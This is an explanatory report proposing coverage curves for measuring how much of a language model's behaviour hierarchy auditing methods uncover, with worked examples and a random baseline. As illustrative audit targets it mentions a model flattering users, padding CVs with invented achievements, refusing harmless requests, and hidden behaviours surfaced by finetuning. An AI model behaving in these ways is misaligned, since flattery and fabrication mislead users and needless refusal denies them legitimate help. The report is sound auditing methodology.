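# Coverage Curves Across the Levels of a Behaviour Hierarchy

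## What does it mean to say that a method has found a fraction of a model's behaviours?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It can respond to a request in many ways, such as answering it, refusing it, flattering the person who made it or inventing a reference. Researchers study these behaviours with two kinds of method. With interpretability methods, they examine the numbers inside the model and look for parts that correspond to something a person can recognise. With evaluation methods, they give the model prompts and record the replies. Both kinds produce a list, which may contain behaviours, internal features or failures. Coverage is the share of the model's behaviours that the list reaches.

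*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that outputs a set of behaviours. An auditor retrains a model in a restricted way on a small, fixed set of prompts and completions. In controlled settings, this reveals hidden behaviours even when the auditor does not know what normally triggers them. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes a method that outputs a set of components inside the model. Expert annotators tried to label 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models and labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence.

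The figure of 127 in 150 is the fraction of the method's own output that people could make sense of. An auditor usually also wants to know what fraction of the model's behaviours the method has found. A list of ten failures is nearly complete if the model has twelve, but covers only a small part of them if the model has a thousand.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a new model with an atlas, a stored catalogue of internal features with descriptions and examples. When the atlas comes from vetted safety models, the paper recommends treating the comparison as a "coverage artifact", and it keeps a separate residual channel for activity that the atlas does not explain. Coverage here is relative to the atlas, so a different atlas would give a different residual.

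### The missing denominator

To calculate the fraction of a model's behaviours that a method has found, we need to know how many behaviours the model has. No model comes with a list of them, so someone has to collect observations of what the model does and decide which ones count as the same behaviour.

That decision can change the answer greatly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations to report how people use the company's Claude models for politics. About 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Suppose an evaluator discovers an odd habit in how Claude answers requests for voting advice. The discovery seems to bear on more than one conversation in twenty if the evaluator files it under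 politics, but on only about one in ten thousand if they file it under voting advice.

In this report, a *behaviour* is a kind of thing a model does, described closely enough that people can recognise separate instances as the same kind. A *behaviour census* is the collection of observed behaviours that we count a method's results against, and a *finding* is one behaviour that the method reports. Because the census holds only observed behaviours, a method could cover all of it and still miss a behaviour that the model has never shown in the sample.

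### How Clio groups a million conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how to turn raw conversations into a hierarchy of groups. Anthropic built the tool to find patterns in how people use Claude without having anyone read the conversations. The election figures above come from Anthropic's short public summary, also titled *Clio* (2024), which has since been updated to give the tool's present name, Anthropic Insights.

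For a general survey of usage, the team took a random sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai during one week in October 2024. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered a fixed question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The team instructed the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names and other identifying details. In Clio, a *facet* is the attribute that such a question asks about.

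Next, an embedding model turned each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so similarity in meaning can be measured as distance. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the summaries into k groups, placing each one in the group whose average was nearest. The analyst must choose k beforehand, and Tamkin and colleagues varied it with the size of the dataset. They report only "thousands" of clusters for the million conversations, because the exact number could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

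A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a name and description for each cluster. Its prompt contained 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 nearby ones from outside it, so that the name would describe what distinguished the cluster. For privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations, so any census built this way misses some rare behaviour.

Thousands of named clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio builds further levels on top:

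- It embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40.
- Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood and merges proposals that duplicate one another.
- Claude assigns every cluster to the parent that fits it best, then renames each parent according to what has landed in it.

The procedure repeats until the number of top-level clusters is roughly what the analyst asked for. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top at the top and L levels, the target number of clusters at each level is the number at the level below multiplied by a constant factor, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). In the team's cost estimate for a run on 100,000 conversations, 1,000 clusters at the base become 100 and then 10.

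Higher levels of the hierarchy group together requests that lower levels separate, as two examples from WildChat, a public collection of chats, show. One user wanted concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Another wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. At the lower two levels, these requests are in separate clusters, one among philosophical questions and the other among technical ones. At the top level, both are in the cluster "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

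Tamkin and colleagues tested the pipeline by hand and with artificial data. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 placements in 183 base clusters and found that on average 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. At the higher levels, they reviewed 1,094 placements and found that 97% of the cluster titles matched their contents.

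For the artificial test, the team generated 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It reached 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which had also made the test chats worse.

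These scores are good, but the team supplied the 20 topics, so the test measured only whether Clio could sort chats into existing categories. It could not show that 20 was the right number, which also matters for coverage. When Clio made its own top-level categories from the same chats, the team compared them qualitatively with the known topics and found most of them sensible. There were some odd groupings, such as a cluster on explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology that included a good part of the questions about geopolitics. Tamkin and colleagues think of conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns users of the tool that there is often "no single best way to divide the data". If so, there is no special reason to use any particular k as the denominator.

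### Requests are not behaviours

Clio's published hierarchies mostly sort users' requests. A cluster of requests for help with a CV may contain conversations in which Claude tidied the CV, padded it with invented achievements or declined to help. An auditor who discovers the padding has found a model behaviour, but can only file it under CVs in a hierarchy of requests. Counting the request clusters with findings is a useful measure of how many areas of use the findings come from, but it doesn't measure the share of behaviours found.

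In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of pipeline on the model's side of the conversation. They started from 700,000 Claude.ai conversations and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude then named the values that the model's replies expressed, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". This gave 3,307 distinct values, which the team grouped into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. They also built a separate tree for the users' tasks, with 6,745 tasks at the base, 458 clusters above them and 30 at the top. The two trees have quite different denominators, and only the tree of values describes the model.

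Even that tree depends on interpretation. Six reviewers checked the values extracted from 80 conversations and agreed with them in 98.8% of cases, but the team did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues also point out that some cases are hard to classify. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, it is arguable whether "religious devotion" is one of the model's values.

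Researchers have since studied behaviour more directly. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with three outside groups, each working from about 250,000 conversations, a University of Oxford team looked at when Claude was warm, refused, disagreed or acted eccentrically. Clio's accuracy figures do not apply to such studies because, as Anthropic notes, Tamkin and colleagues measured accuracy on conversation topics and did not validate judgements about what the model did. Facets that require a judgement about every conversation are especially risky. If Claude is asked to name a fault in each conversation, it will name one even where there was hardly any fault, so the census will overcount failures.

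### Trees, cuts and the coverage fraction

A *behaviour hierarchy* is a tree that groups the behaviours in a census into broad clusters and divides each cluster into narrower ones. The single behaviours at the bottom are the *leaves*.

Agglomerative clustering builds such a tree from the bottom up. Every item starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters until one cluster holds everything. Divisive clustering works from the top down, starting with everything in one cluster and repeatedly splitting it. Clio also builds upward, but it forms many parents at once and uses a language model to choose each cluster's parent. Tamkin and colleagues also tried standard agglomerative methods and found the results worse.

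A merged tree is usually drawn as a *dendrogram*. The leaves are in a row along the bottom, a bracket joins each pair of clusters that merge, and the height of the bracket shows how unlike the two were. A horizontal line across the dendrogram, called a *cut*, divides the whole census into k separate clusters, one for each branch it crosses. A higher cut gives fewer, larger clusters. The algorithm does not need k in advance, but anyone who wants separate clusters must still cut the tree somewhere, as both *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) and the online textbook from Stanford NLP point out.

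At a given cut, a cluster is covered if it contains at least one finding. The *coverage fraction* is the fraction of clusters at that cut that are covered.

Suppose a census contains ten behaviours, each of them a leaf. Five are ways of agreeing too readily with the user, such as praising a weak poem or dropping a correct answer under pressure, and five are ways of refusing harmless requests. An auditing method reports one finding, the praise for the poem. The method has covered 1 of 10 clusters (10%) if the cut is at the leaves, but 1 of 2 (50%) if the cut is one level higher, where only the two broad clusters remain. Only the cut differs between the two calculations. The claim that the method "finds half of the model's behaviours" is therefore correct for the higher cut but badly misleading about the leaves.

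The spread is wider in a larger tree. In the values hierarchy of Huang and colleagues, one finding would cover 20% of the 5 top clusters, just under 4% of the 26 clusters below them, about 0.4% of the 266 below those, and 0.03% of the 3,307 single values.

### The proposal and its status

The proposal is to report the coverage fraction at every cut of the behaviour hierarchy, from coarsest to finest, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve can serve as a single-number summary.

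Parts of this are established practice in other fields. In protein biology, *PUFFIN* (2026) defines coverage for K clusters as the fraction of all functional terms that at least one cluster represents. The arithmetic is similar, although there the denominator counts terms and the clusters cover them. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) reports coverage at each level of a taxonomy, but there coverage is the share of samples for which the classifier makes a sufficiently confident prediction.

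The closest match comes from image retrieval. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) tests methods for finding images of a rare category and measures how much of the category's variety each method covers when that variety is divided into 16, 32 or 64 clusters. Coverage was higher with fewer clusters. The paper's own method ranked first at all three settings, but the order of its rivals changed between settings. These results give three points on a coverage curve for images. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report the full curve for a language model's behaviours.

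## How is coverage computed at every level of the hierarchy?

To draw a coverage curve, an evaluator needs a behaviour hierarchy and the list of a method's findings. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Match each finding to the leaf that describes the same behaviour.
2. Mark that leaf and every cluster above it, up to the root, the single cluster that holds the whole census.
3. At each cut, count the marked clusters and divide by the number of clusters at that cut.
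4. Plot the fractions in order, from the coarsest cut to the finest.

After step 2, the marked clusters are exactly those that contain at least one finding. A second finding in the same cluster makes no difference at that level, though it may mark a new cluster at a lower level.

Software testers already count this way. JaCoCo, a tool that measures how much of a Java program a set of tests runs, counts a method (a named block of code) as executed if at least one of its instructions ran, and a class (a group of methods) as executed if at least one of its methods ran (JaCoCo, *Coverage Counters*). *CoPHE* (Falis, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to a hierarchy of medical codes, where a parent code counts as present if any of its children is present.

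Write m(k) for the number of covered clusters at the cut with k clusters. The coverage fraction is

c(k) = m(k) / k

This formula gives every cluster the same importance, whether it holds ten conversations or ten thousand. Weighted coverage takes size into account. If the census holds N conversations and cluster i holds n_i of them, then

w(k) = (sum of n_i over the covered clusters) / N

The coverage fraction is the share of kinds of behaviour that a method has reached, and weighted coverage is the share of conversations that belong to those kinds.

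### An example with 16 behaviours

For example, a census of 16 behaviours, numbered 1 to 16, might form a balanced binary tree. The root splits into two halves (1–8 and 9–16), each half into two quarters, each quarter into two pairs, and each pair into two leaves. The cuts at successive levels therefore have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 clusters.

Method A finds behaviours 1, 6 and 11, which are in three different quarters of the tree. Method B finds the eight behaviours from 9 to 16, which make up one half. Method C also finds eight behaviours, but they are the odd-numbered ones, one from each pair.

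For method A, the single cluster at k = 1 contains a finding, so coverage is 1. At k = 2, behaviours 1 and 6 cover the first half and behaviour 11 covers the second, so coverage is again 1. The method has reached three of the four quarters at k = 4, three of the eight pairs at k = 8, and three of the sixteen leaves at k = 16. The same procedure gives the other two curves.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
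|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 findings in different quarters | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| B: 8 findings filling one half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: 8 findings, one in each pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If every behaviour is equally common, weighted coverage gives the same table, because all the clusters at a cut are the same size. Suppose instead that the census holds 1,000 conversations, with 850 in behaviour 1 and 10 in each of the others. Method A's weighted curve becomes 1, 1, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.87, because one of its three findings is behaviour 1. Method B's curve falls to 0.08 at every cut after the first, although it has found half of the behaviours.

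### Limits on the shape of the curve

In any tree, the only cluster at k = 1 is the root, which contains every leaf, so any method with at least one finding has a coverage of 1. The first point of the curve therefore doesn't measure how good the method is. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, uses its root terms similarly. Its *Introduction to GO annotations* explains that curators attach a gene to the root when nobody has demonstrated a role for it.

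At the finest cut, every cluster is a single leaf, so the coverage fraction is the number of distinct leaves found divided by the total number of leaves, which is ordinary recall.

Between the two ends, the number of findings limits coverage. A method with f findings can cover at most f clusters at any cut, so c(k) cannot exceed f/k, or 1 if f/k is larger than 1. Methods A and C reach this limit at every cut. The limit can be very low in a large tree. In the values hierarchy of Huang and colleagues, a method with 100 findings could cover every cluster at the top two levels, but at most 38% of the 266 clusters below them and 3% of the 3,307 single values.

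Coverage in a balanced tree also has a lower bound. Each cluster at cut k of the 16-leaf tree holds 16/k leaves, so f findings must occupy at least f × k/16 of the k clusters, and coverage must be at least f/16. Method B's findings sit as close together as possible, and its coverage equals this bound at every cut except the root.

Weighted coverage stays the same or falls as the cuts get finer, because each finer cut splits the clusters of a coarser one. If a cluster contains no findings, neither do its parts, so it adds nothing to weighted coverage before or after the split. If a cluster contains a finding, its covered parts together hold at most as many conversations as the whole cluster did.

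The unweighted fraction has no such guarantee. The census of ten behaviours from the previous section has one broad cluster for agreeing too readily and one for refusing harmless requests. If a method finds that the model praises weak poems and that it drops correct answers under pressure, both findings fall in the first cluster, so coverage is 1 of 2, or 50%. If the next cut divides that cluster into praising the user's work and giving way to the user, each part contains a finding, and coverage rises to 2 of 3, or 67%. At the leaves, it falls to 2 of 10, or 20%.

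When one cluster splits into two, k becomes k + 1. If both parts contain findings, m also goes up by one, and the fraction changes from m/k to (m + 1)/(k + 1), an increase of (k − m) / (k(k + 1)). This increase is zero only if the method had already covered every cluster. If only one part or neither contains findings, m stays the same and the fraction falls by m / (k(k + 1)).

The coverage fraction therefore falls when the clustering algorithm divides an area without findings into many small clusters, even though the method's findings are the same. Weighted coverage doesn't change in this case, but it depends heavily on the most common behaviours, and an auditor may care most about rare ones. It makes sense to plot both measures.

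### Which clusters to count

Step 2 works if every cluster has exactly one parent. Clio's hierarchies meet this condition because Tamkin and colleagues' prompts require Claude to choose one parent for each cluster, even when several would fit. Other classifications allow a class to have several parents, as *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) points out. One finding could then mark several clusters at the same level, and the ceiling of f/k would no longer hold.

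The number of points on the curve also depends on the tree. An agglomerative algorithm produces a cut into k clusters for every k from 1 to the number of leaves, while a Clio hierarchy with 1,000, 100 and 10 clusters gives only three points, plus the root. The sizes of Clio's levels are targets, and the prompts let Claude return between half and one and a half times the requested number of categories, so the denominator must be the number of clusters Claude actually produced.

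Both counts must also come from the same tree. The sequence database CNGB publishes a progress page for the second phase of the Earth BioGenome Project, an effort to sequence the genomes of the world's complex organisms. For one set of targets, the page lists 1,566 of 6,701 genera (23%), 507 of 879 families (58%) and 185 of 238 orders (78%). These are three points on a coverage curve over the tree of life. But at the next level up, the page lists 61 of 60 classes (102%), which can only happen if the numerator includes a class missing from the denominator. An evaluator would make the same mistake by counting findings that match nothing in the census.

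Leaves at different depths cause another difficulty. Falis and colleagues work with ICD-9, a classification of medical conditions in which codes have two, one or no digits after the point. In their example, a patient's record has the true codes 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9, and a model predicts 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41. The predictions include one of the three true codes, so recall is 33%. Dropping the second digit raises recall to 67% (two of three), and at the level of 364, where there is only one true code, recall is 100%.

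However, Falis and colleagues report 50% for their finest level, because that level contains only codes with two digits and leaves out 364.9. A cut in a behaviour hierarchy has to divide the whole census, so a leaf that ends early should stay in the count at all finer cuts as its own cluster. In the medical example, this gives 33% again.

The example also shows how an error can earn credit at coarser levels. The model predicted 364.21 when the truth was 364.24, and the two codes become the same once the last digit is dropped. Similarly, in an audit, if a method reports a kind of flattery that the model doesn't show and the evaluator files the report under flattery anyway, the method will cover the flattery cluster at every coarse cut. The formulas contain no penalty for false findings, so the evaluator has to check each finding before marking any cluster as covered. Whoever does the matching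 also needs the option of answering "no match", because under Clio's rule that something must always fit, every finding would end up somewhere in the tree.

### How many findings should it take to cover a cluster?

Under the definition used so far, one finding is enough to cover a cluster. This is generous for a large cluster, where the method may have found only one of hundreds of behaviours. An evaluator could instead require at least two findings, or require the method to find half or all of the cluster's leaves. The results for the three methods under these rules are below.

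| Rule | Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two findings | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least half of the leaves | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every leaf | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
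| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two methods. At k = 4, if one finding is enough, method C has covered everything and method B only half. If the rule requires every leaf, B has still covered half, but C has covered nothing.

If a cluster must contain two findings to count as covered, no method can score above zero at the finest cut, where each cluster holds only one behaviour. Requiring half of a cluster's leaves to be findings avoids this, but the proof that weighted coverage never rises with k then no longer holds. Method A, for example, rises from 0 at k = 4 to 0.375 at k = 8, because a single finding makes up a quarter of a four-leaf cluster but half of a two-leaf cluster.

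Under the strictest rule, weighted coverage never falls as the cuts get finer, because every part of a completely covered cluster is also completely covered. At the leaves, it equals weighted coverage under the one-finding rule. At any cut, the gap between the two weighted curves is the share of the census in clusters that the method has only partly covered. JaCoCo shows the same distinction for lines of code by colouring a line red if none of its instructions ran, yellow if some did and green if all did.

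It is probably best to keep the one-finding rule for the main curve, because it has the simplest meaning, and to store the number of findings in each cluster so that readers can apply a stricter rule. Falis and colleagues argue for keeping such counts. In their example, the model predicted four codes under the parent 364 when only three were true, and a yes-or-no mark at 364 hides the extra one. They instead add up the codes under each parent, so 364 gets three correct predictions and one extra.

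When they scored three existing models on hospital discharge summaries, using the 50 most frequent codes, the change was small. The best model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that are correct, was 68.5 with yes-or-no marks, 66.5 with counts, and 64.2 without the hierarchy. The three models ranked in the same order each time. But three models on one dataset are weak evidence that the rule does not matter, and methods B and C show how much it can matter when one method's findings are bunched together and another's are spread out.

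### Findings that are broader than any leaf

Auditors often report something like "the model flatters users". This matches a cluster inside the tree, but no particular leaf. Suppose that behaviours 9 to 16 are all forms of flattery and that this sentence is a method's only finding. The evaluator could credit it in several ways:

| Treatment of the broad finding | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
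|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the flattery cluster and those above it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also mark everything below it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assign it to the most similar leaf | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If the evaluator marks everything below the flattery cluster as covered, one sentence produces the same curve that method B got by finding eight separate behaviours. A method could then do very well by reporting a few generalities. Assigning the finding to the most similar leaf gives the method less credit, but for a specific discovery that it didn't make.

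Researchers who evaluate text classifiers have met the same problem. Kosmopoulos and colleagues call choosing an ancestor of the correct class under-specialisation, and think a classifier should lose less credit for it than for choosing an unrelated class. They describe some measures that add the ancestors of each predicted class before scoring, and another that adds the descendants. They also discuss a measure that reduces the penalty for stopping too high in the hierarchy, but say it tends to favour systems that stop early.

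In the Gene Ontology, a positive statement about a term also applies to the broader terms above it. A negative statement also applies to the narrower terms below it, so a protein that lacks kinase activity lacks every specific type of it. The same reasoning works for behaviours. A model that praises weak poems flatters users, but it need not flatter them in all eight ways.

A broad finding should mark its own cluster and every cluster above it, but none below. Weighted coverage still never rises as the cut gets finer, because every cluster above a marked one is also marked. At the finest cut, the curve's value is the recall of the findings that were specific enough to match a leaf.

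A method that reports a general behaviour can still earn credit for the specific behaviours under it if it has evidence for them. An auditor who reports flattery in general may have transcripts of the model praising a weak poem and abandoning a correct answer, and the evaluator can match those to leaves. An interpretability researcher might find an internal feature that seems to drive every kind of flattery. If they test it on examples of all eight behaviours and it works on five, the method has five findings.

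Reporting both a general claim and a specific instance of it earns no extra credit under the one-finding rule, because the instance already marks every cluster above it. Reporting both would inflate the score if the evaluator counted findings. Kosmopoulos and colleagues deal with a similar inflation by removing any class from the list if one of its descendants is also there.

### NIST's combinatorial coverage

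Software testers have long reported coverage at several levels of detail. A program with many settings has too many combinations to test them all, so testers check whether every combination of values within small groups of settings, such as pairs or triples, appears in at least one test. The number of settings in each group is called the strength, t. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have developed ways to measure how many of these combinations an existing set of tests covers.

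*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four binary variables, a, b, c and d, and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The variables form six pairs, each with four possible settings (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 pair settings in all.

The tests include all four settings for only two of the six pairs, bd and cd. Kuhn and colleagues call this fraction, 2/6 or 33%, simple coverage. Three other pairs have three of their four settings, and the pair bc has two. Altogether, the tests include 19 of the 24 settings, so total coverage is 79%.

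If we treat each pair as a cluster and its four settings as leaves, simple coverage is the every-leaf rule and total coverage is the recall of leaves. Kuhn and colleagues also allow thresholds in between. The four tests cover at least half of the settings for all six pairs (100%), at least three quarters for five pairs (83%), and every setting for two pairs (33%), so the score depends on the rule.

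Strength provides the series of levels. Kuhn and colleagues give total coverage only for pairs in this example, but anyone can count the other strengths from the four tests. By our own calculation, the results are:

| Strength | Settings covered | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1-way (single variables) | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| 2-way (pairs) | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| 3-way (triples) | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| 4-way (all four variables) | 4 of 16 | 25% |

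This series behaves much like a coverage curve, but the settings do not form a tree, because a triple setting such as a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 contains three pair settings and so has three parents. The proof for weighted coverage does not apply directly, but a similar one works when all the variables have the same number of values. Every covered triple setting contains three covered pair settings, and every pair setting belongs to the same number of triple settings. The covered share of triples therefore can't be larger than the covered share of pairs, and the same argument applies to each step up in strength.

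NIST's researchers developed these measures for a real set of spacecraft tests. On their web page, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe 7,489 tests of a system with 82 variables. Engineers had designed the tests to check normal operation, faults and performance, without trying to cover combinations. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every possible setting. Total coverage was 94% for pairs but only 54% for groups of five. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists the figures for this and other systems:

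| Tests | 2-way | 3-way | 4-way | 5-way | 6-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.697 | – |
| Spacecraft control | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.668 | 0.536 | – |
| Spacecraft component | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.819 | 0.658 | 0.467 |
| Train control | 0.830 | 0.550 | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.100 |

The table shows that engineers can compute and publish coverage at several levels for large, real systems. It doesn't rank the test teams, because the systems are different and have different numbers of variables.

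NIST also uses the phrase "area under the curve", but for something different from the area proposed for behaviour hierarchies. Its graph covers only one strength, showing what fraction of the pairs reach each degree of coverage. In the four-test example, a third of the pairs are at 100%, half are at 75% and a sixth are at 50%. The area is (1/3 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.75) + (1/6 × 0.5) = 19/24, which equals total 2-way coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, a poster by Simos, Kleine and colleagues, labels 19/24 as the area under the curve. The area under a behaviour coverage curve is an average across levels, which in NIST's terms would mean averaging the 2-way, 3-way and higher figures together.

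The denominator in combinatorial testing depends on human choices, just as it does in a behaviour census. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests AI systems that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors determines what full coverage guarantees. Suppose a tester has ten ways to alter the image and ten ways to alter the question, and each set of ten consists of two families of change at five levels of strength. If the tester treats the image change and the question change as two factors, full 2-way coverage takes all 100 combinations. If the tester instead treats family and level as separate factors, 25 tests can be enough to truthfully report full 2-way coverage, although 75 of the 100 combinations then go untested.

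*M³-Test* also cites evidence that test sets with higher neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, do not always find more defects. It therefore judges a test set by the failures it exposes, not by input coverage alone. A behaviour coverage curve has less of this problem because its numerator counts behaviours that a method has found. It would have the same weakness if an evaluator marked a cluster as covered just because the method had sent prompts in that area.

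## What does the curve show that a single fraction hides?

Methods B and C in the 16-behaviour example each find eight behaviours, so both have a recall of 50%. But method B finds nothing in half of the tree, while method C finds a behaviour in every pair. An auditor who knows only the recall can't tell whether a method has one large gap or many small ones. The coverage curve distinguishes the two cases because its shape depends on where the findings lie in the tree as well as how many there are.

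We can make this exact by splitting recall into breadth and depth. At any cut, let breadth be the share of all leaves that lie in covered clusters, and let depth be the share of those leaves that the method has found. Then

recall = breadth × depth

At the cut with four clusters, method B has a breadth of 0.5 and a depth of 1, because it found everything in the two clusters it reached. Method C has a breadth of 1 and a depth of 0.5. Method A, with its three findings, has a breadth of 0.75 and a depth of 0.25, which multiply to give its recall of 0.1875.

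Breadth equals weighted coverage when every leaf has equal weight. In a balanced tree, breadth also equals the coverage fraction, so dividing the curve's final height by its height at any cut gives the depth at that cut.

### What the shapes mean

A curve that drops at the coarse cuts and then levels off, like method B's, shows that the method missed whole branches of the tree but searched the others thoroughly. Running the same method for longer would probably not help much. The auditor needs different prompts, or a different method, to reach the missed branches.

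If the curve stays high until the fine cuts and then drops, like method C's, the method has found something in every broad area, and the behaviours it has missed are similar to ones it has found. For example, it may have found that the model praises weak poems but missed that the model also praises weak essays. The auditor can look for the missing behaviours by varying the prompts that produced the existing findings.

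Recall is the last point on the curve, so the curve can stay near 1 throughout only if recall is near 1. With equal weights, a method with 95% recall has a weighted coverage of at least 95% at every cut, so the curve adds almost nothing to the recall figure. The curve is most useful when recall is low or moderate.

With very few findings, the curve falls steeply whatever method is used, because coverage cannot exceed f/k. To judge how well a method's findings are spread, we need to compare its curve with the one the same number of findings would produce by chance.

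### The random baseline

Suppose we draw f findings at random, without repeats, from the N leaves of the tree. Let n_i now be the number of leaves in cluster i, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a.

There are C(N, f) possible sets of findings. In C(N − n_i, f) of them, every finding falls outside cluster i. The chance that cluster i contains at least one finding is therefore

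1 − C(N − n_i, f) / C(N, f)

The random baseline at a cut is the average of this chance over the k clusters. The clusters are not independent, because each finding can be in only one of them, but this doesn't affect the average.

In the 16-leaf tree, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight findings, and 495 of them avoid a given quarter. A random set of eight therefore reaches that quarter with probability 1 − 495/12,870, or 0.96. The table gives the baseline at each cut and how far each method lies above or below it.

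| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for 8 findings | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Method B minus baseline | 0 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Method C minus baseline | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.23 | 0 |
| Baseline for 3 findings | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Method A minus baseline | 0 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0 |

The differences are zero at both ends, where coverage depends only on the number of findings, so only the cuts in between show how spread out the findings are.

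Method B's findings are much more concentrated than expected by chance. Only 6 of the 12,870 possible sets fit into two quarters, so a random set would match B's result at k = 4 about once in 2,145 draws. Method C's findings are more evenly spread than expected by chance. Its full coverage at k = 4 is common, since about 85% of random sets reach all four quarters, but only 2% have one finding in each of the eight pairs, as C does.

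The formula is much older than the proposal. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert gave it in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971) as the expected number of species in a random sample of individuals from a larger collection. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction and use it to compare collections of different sizes. The individuals correspond to our leaves and the species to our clusters. Hurlbert was correcting an earlier formula by Sanders, which overestimated the number of species by 12% to 53% in four of five test cases.

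The mathematician George Pólya had published the same formula in 1930, in a German paper translated into English in Kerr's *Translation of and commentary on George H. Pólya's (1930) "Eine Wahrscheinlichkeitsaufgabe in der Pflanzensoziologie"* (2025). Pólya wanted to know how many genera a random selection of species would contain. This is even closer to our problem because species and genera are two levels of one tree. The botanist A. Maillefer had estimated the answer for Switzerland by drawing written notes at random. For 200 species, the draws gave about 144 genera, and Pólya's formula gives about 143.

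Gotelli and Colwell (2001) explain in *Quantifying biodiversity* that any small random sample has fewer species per genus than a large one. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and some biologists who ignored the effect of sample size wrongly took this as evidence that closely related species compete and drive each other out. Once researchers allowed for it, islands turned out to have slightly more species per genus than expected, the opposite of what the competition theory predicts.

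An evaluator could make the same mistake with method A by concluding that it searches broadly. Its three findings are in three different quarters, but 46% of random sets of three are spread just as widely, so the curve is hardly any evidence of a broad search.

### How far from the baseline is unusual?

Random sets vary around the average, so an evaluator also needs to know how much they vary. Nipperess and Matsen (2012) derived this variance for evolutionary trees in *The mean and variance of phylogenetic diversity under rarefaction*. Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of the branches that lead from the root to a set of species. A branch counts if at least one species in the set lies below it, which matches the one-finding rule for clusters.

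Write q(i) for the chance that random findings miss cluster i, and q(i, j) for the chance that they miss both i and j. The variance of the number of covered clusters is the sum of

q(i, j) − q(i) × q(j)

over all ordered pairs of clusters, including each cluster paired with itself. Dividing the square root of the variance by k gives the standard deviation of the coverage fraction. For eight findings in the 16-leaf tree, this is about 0.09 at both k = 4 and k = 8. Method B is therefore about five standard deviations below the baseline at k = 4, and method C is about two and a half above it at k = 8.

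Simulation is an alternative to the formula. Nipperess and Matsen tried both on 582 shrub stems from a forest in Queensland, with 2,000 random subsamples at each sample size. The averages agreed closely, but even with that many subsamples the simulated variance was somewhat off, so an evaluator who simulates should use many.

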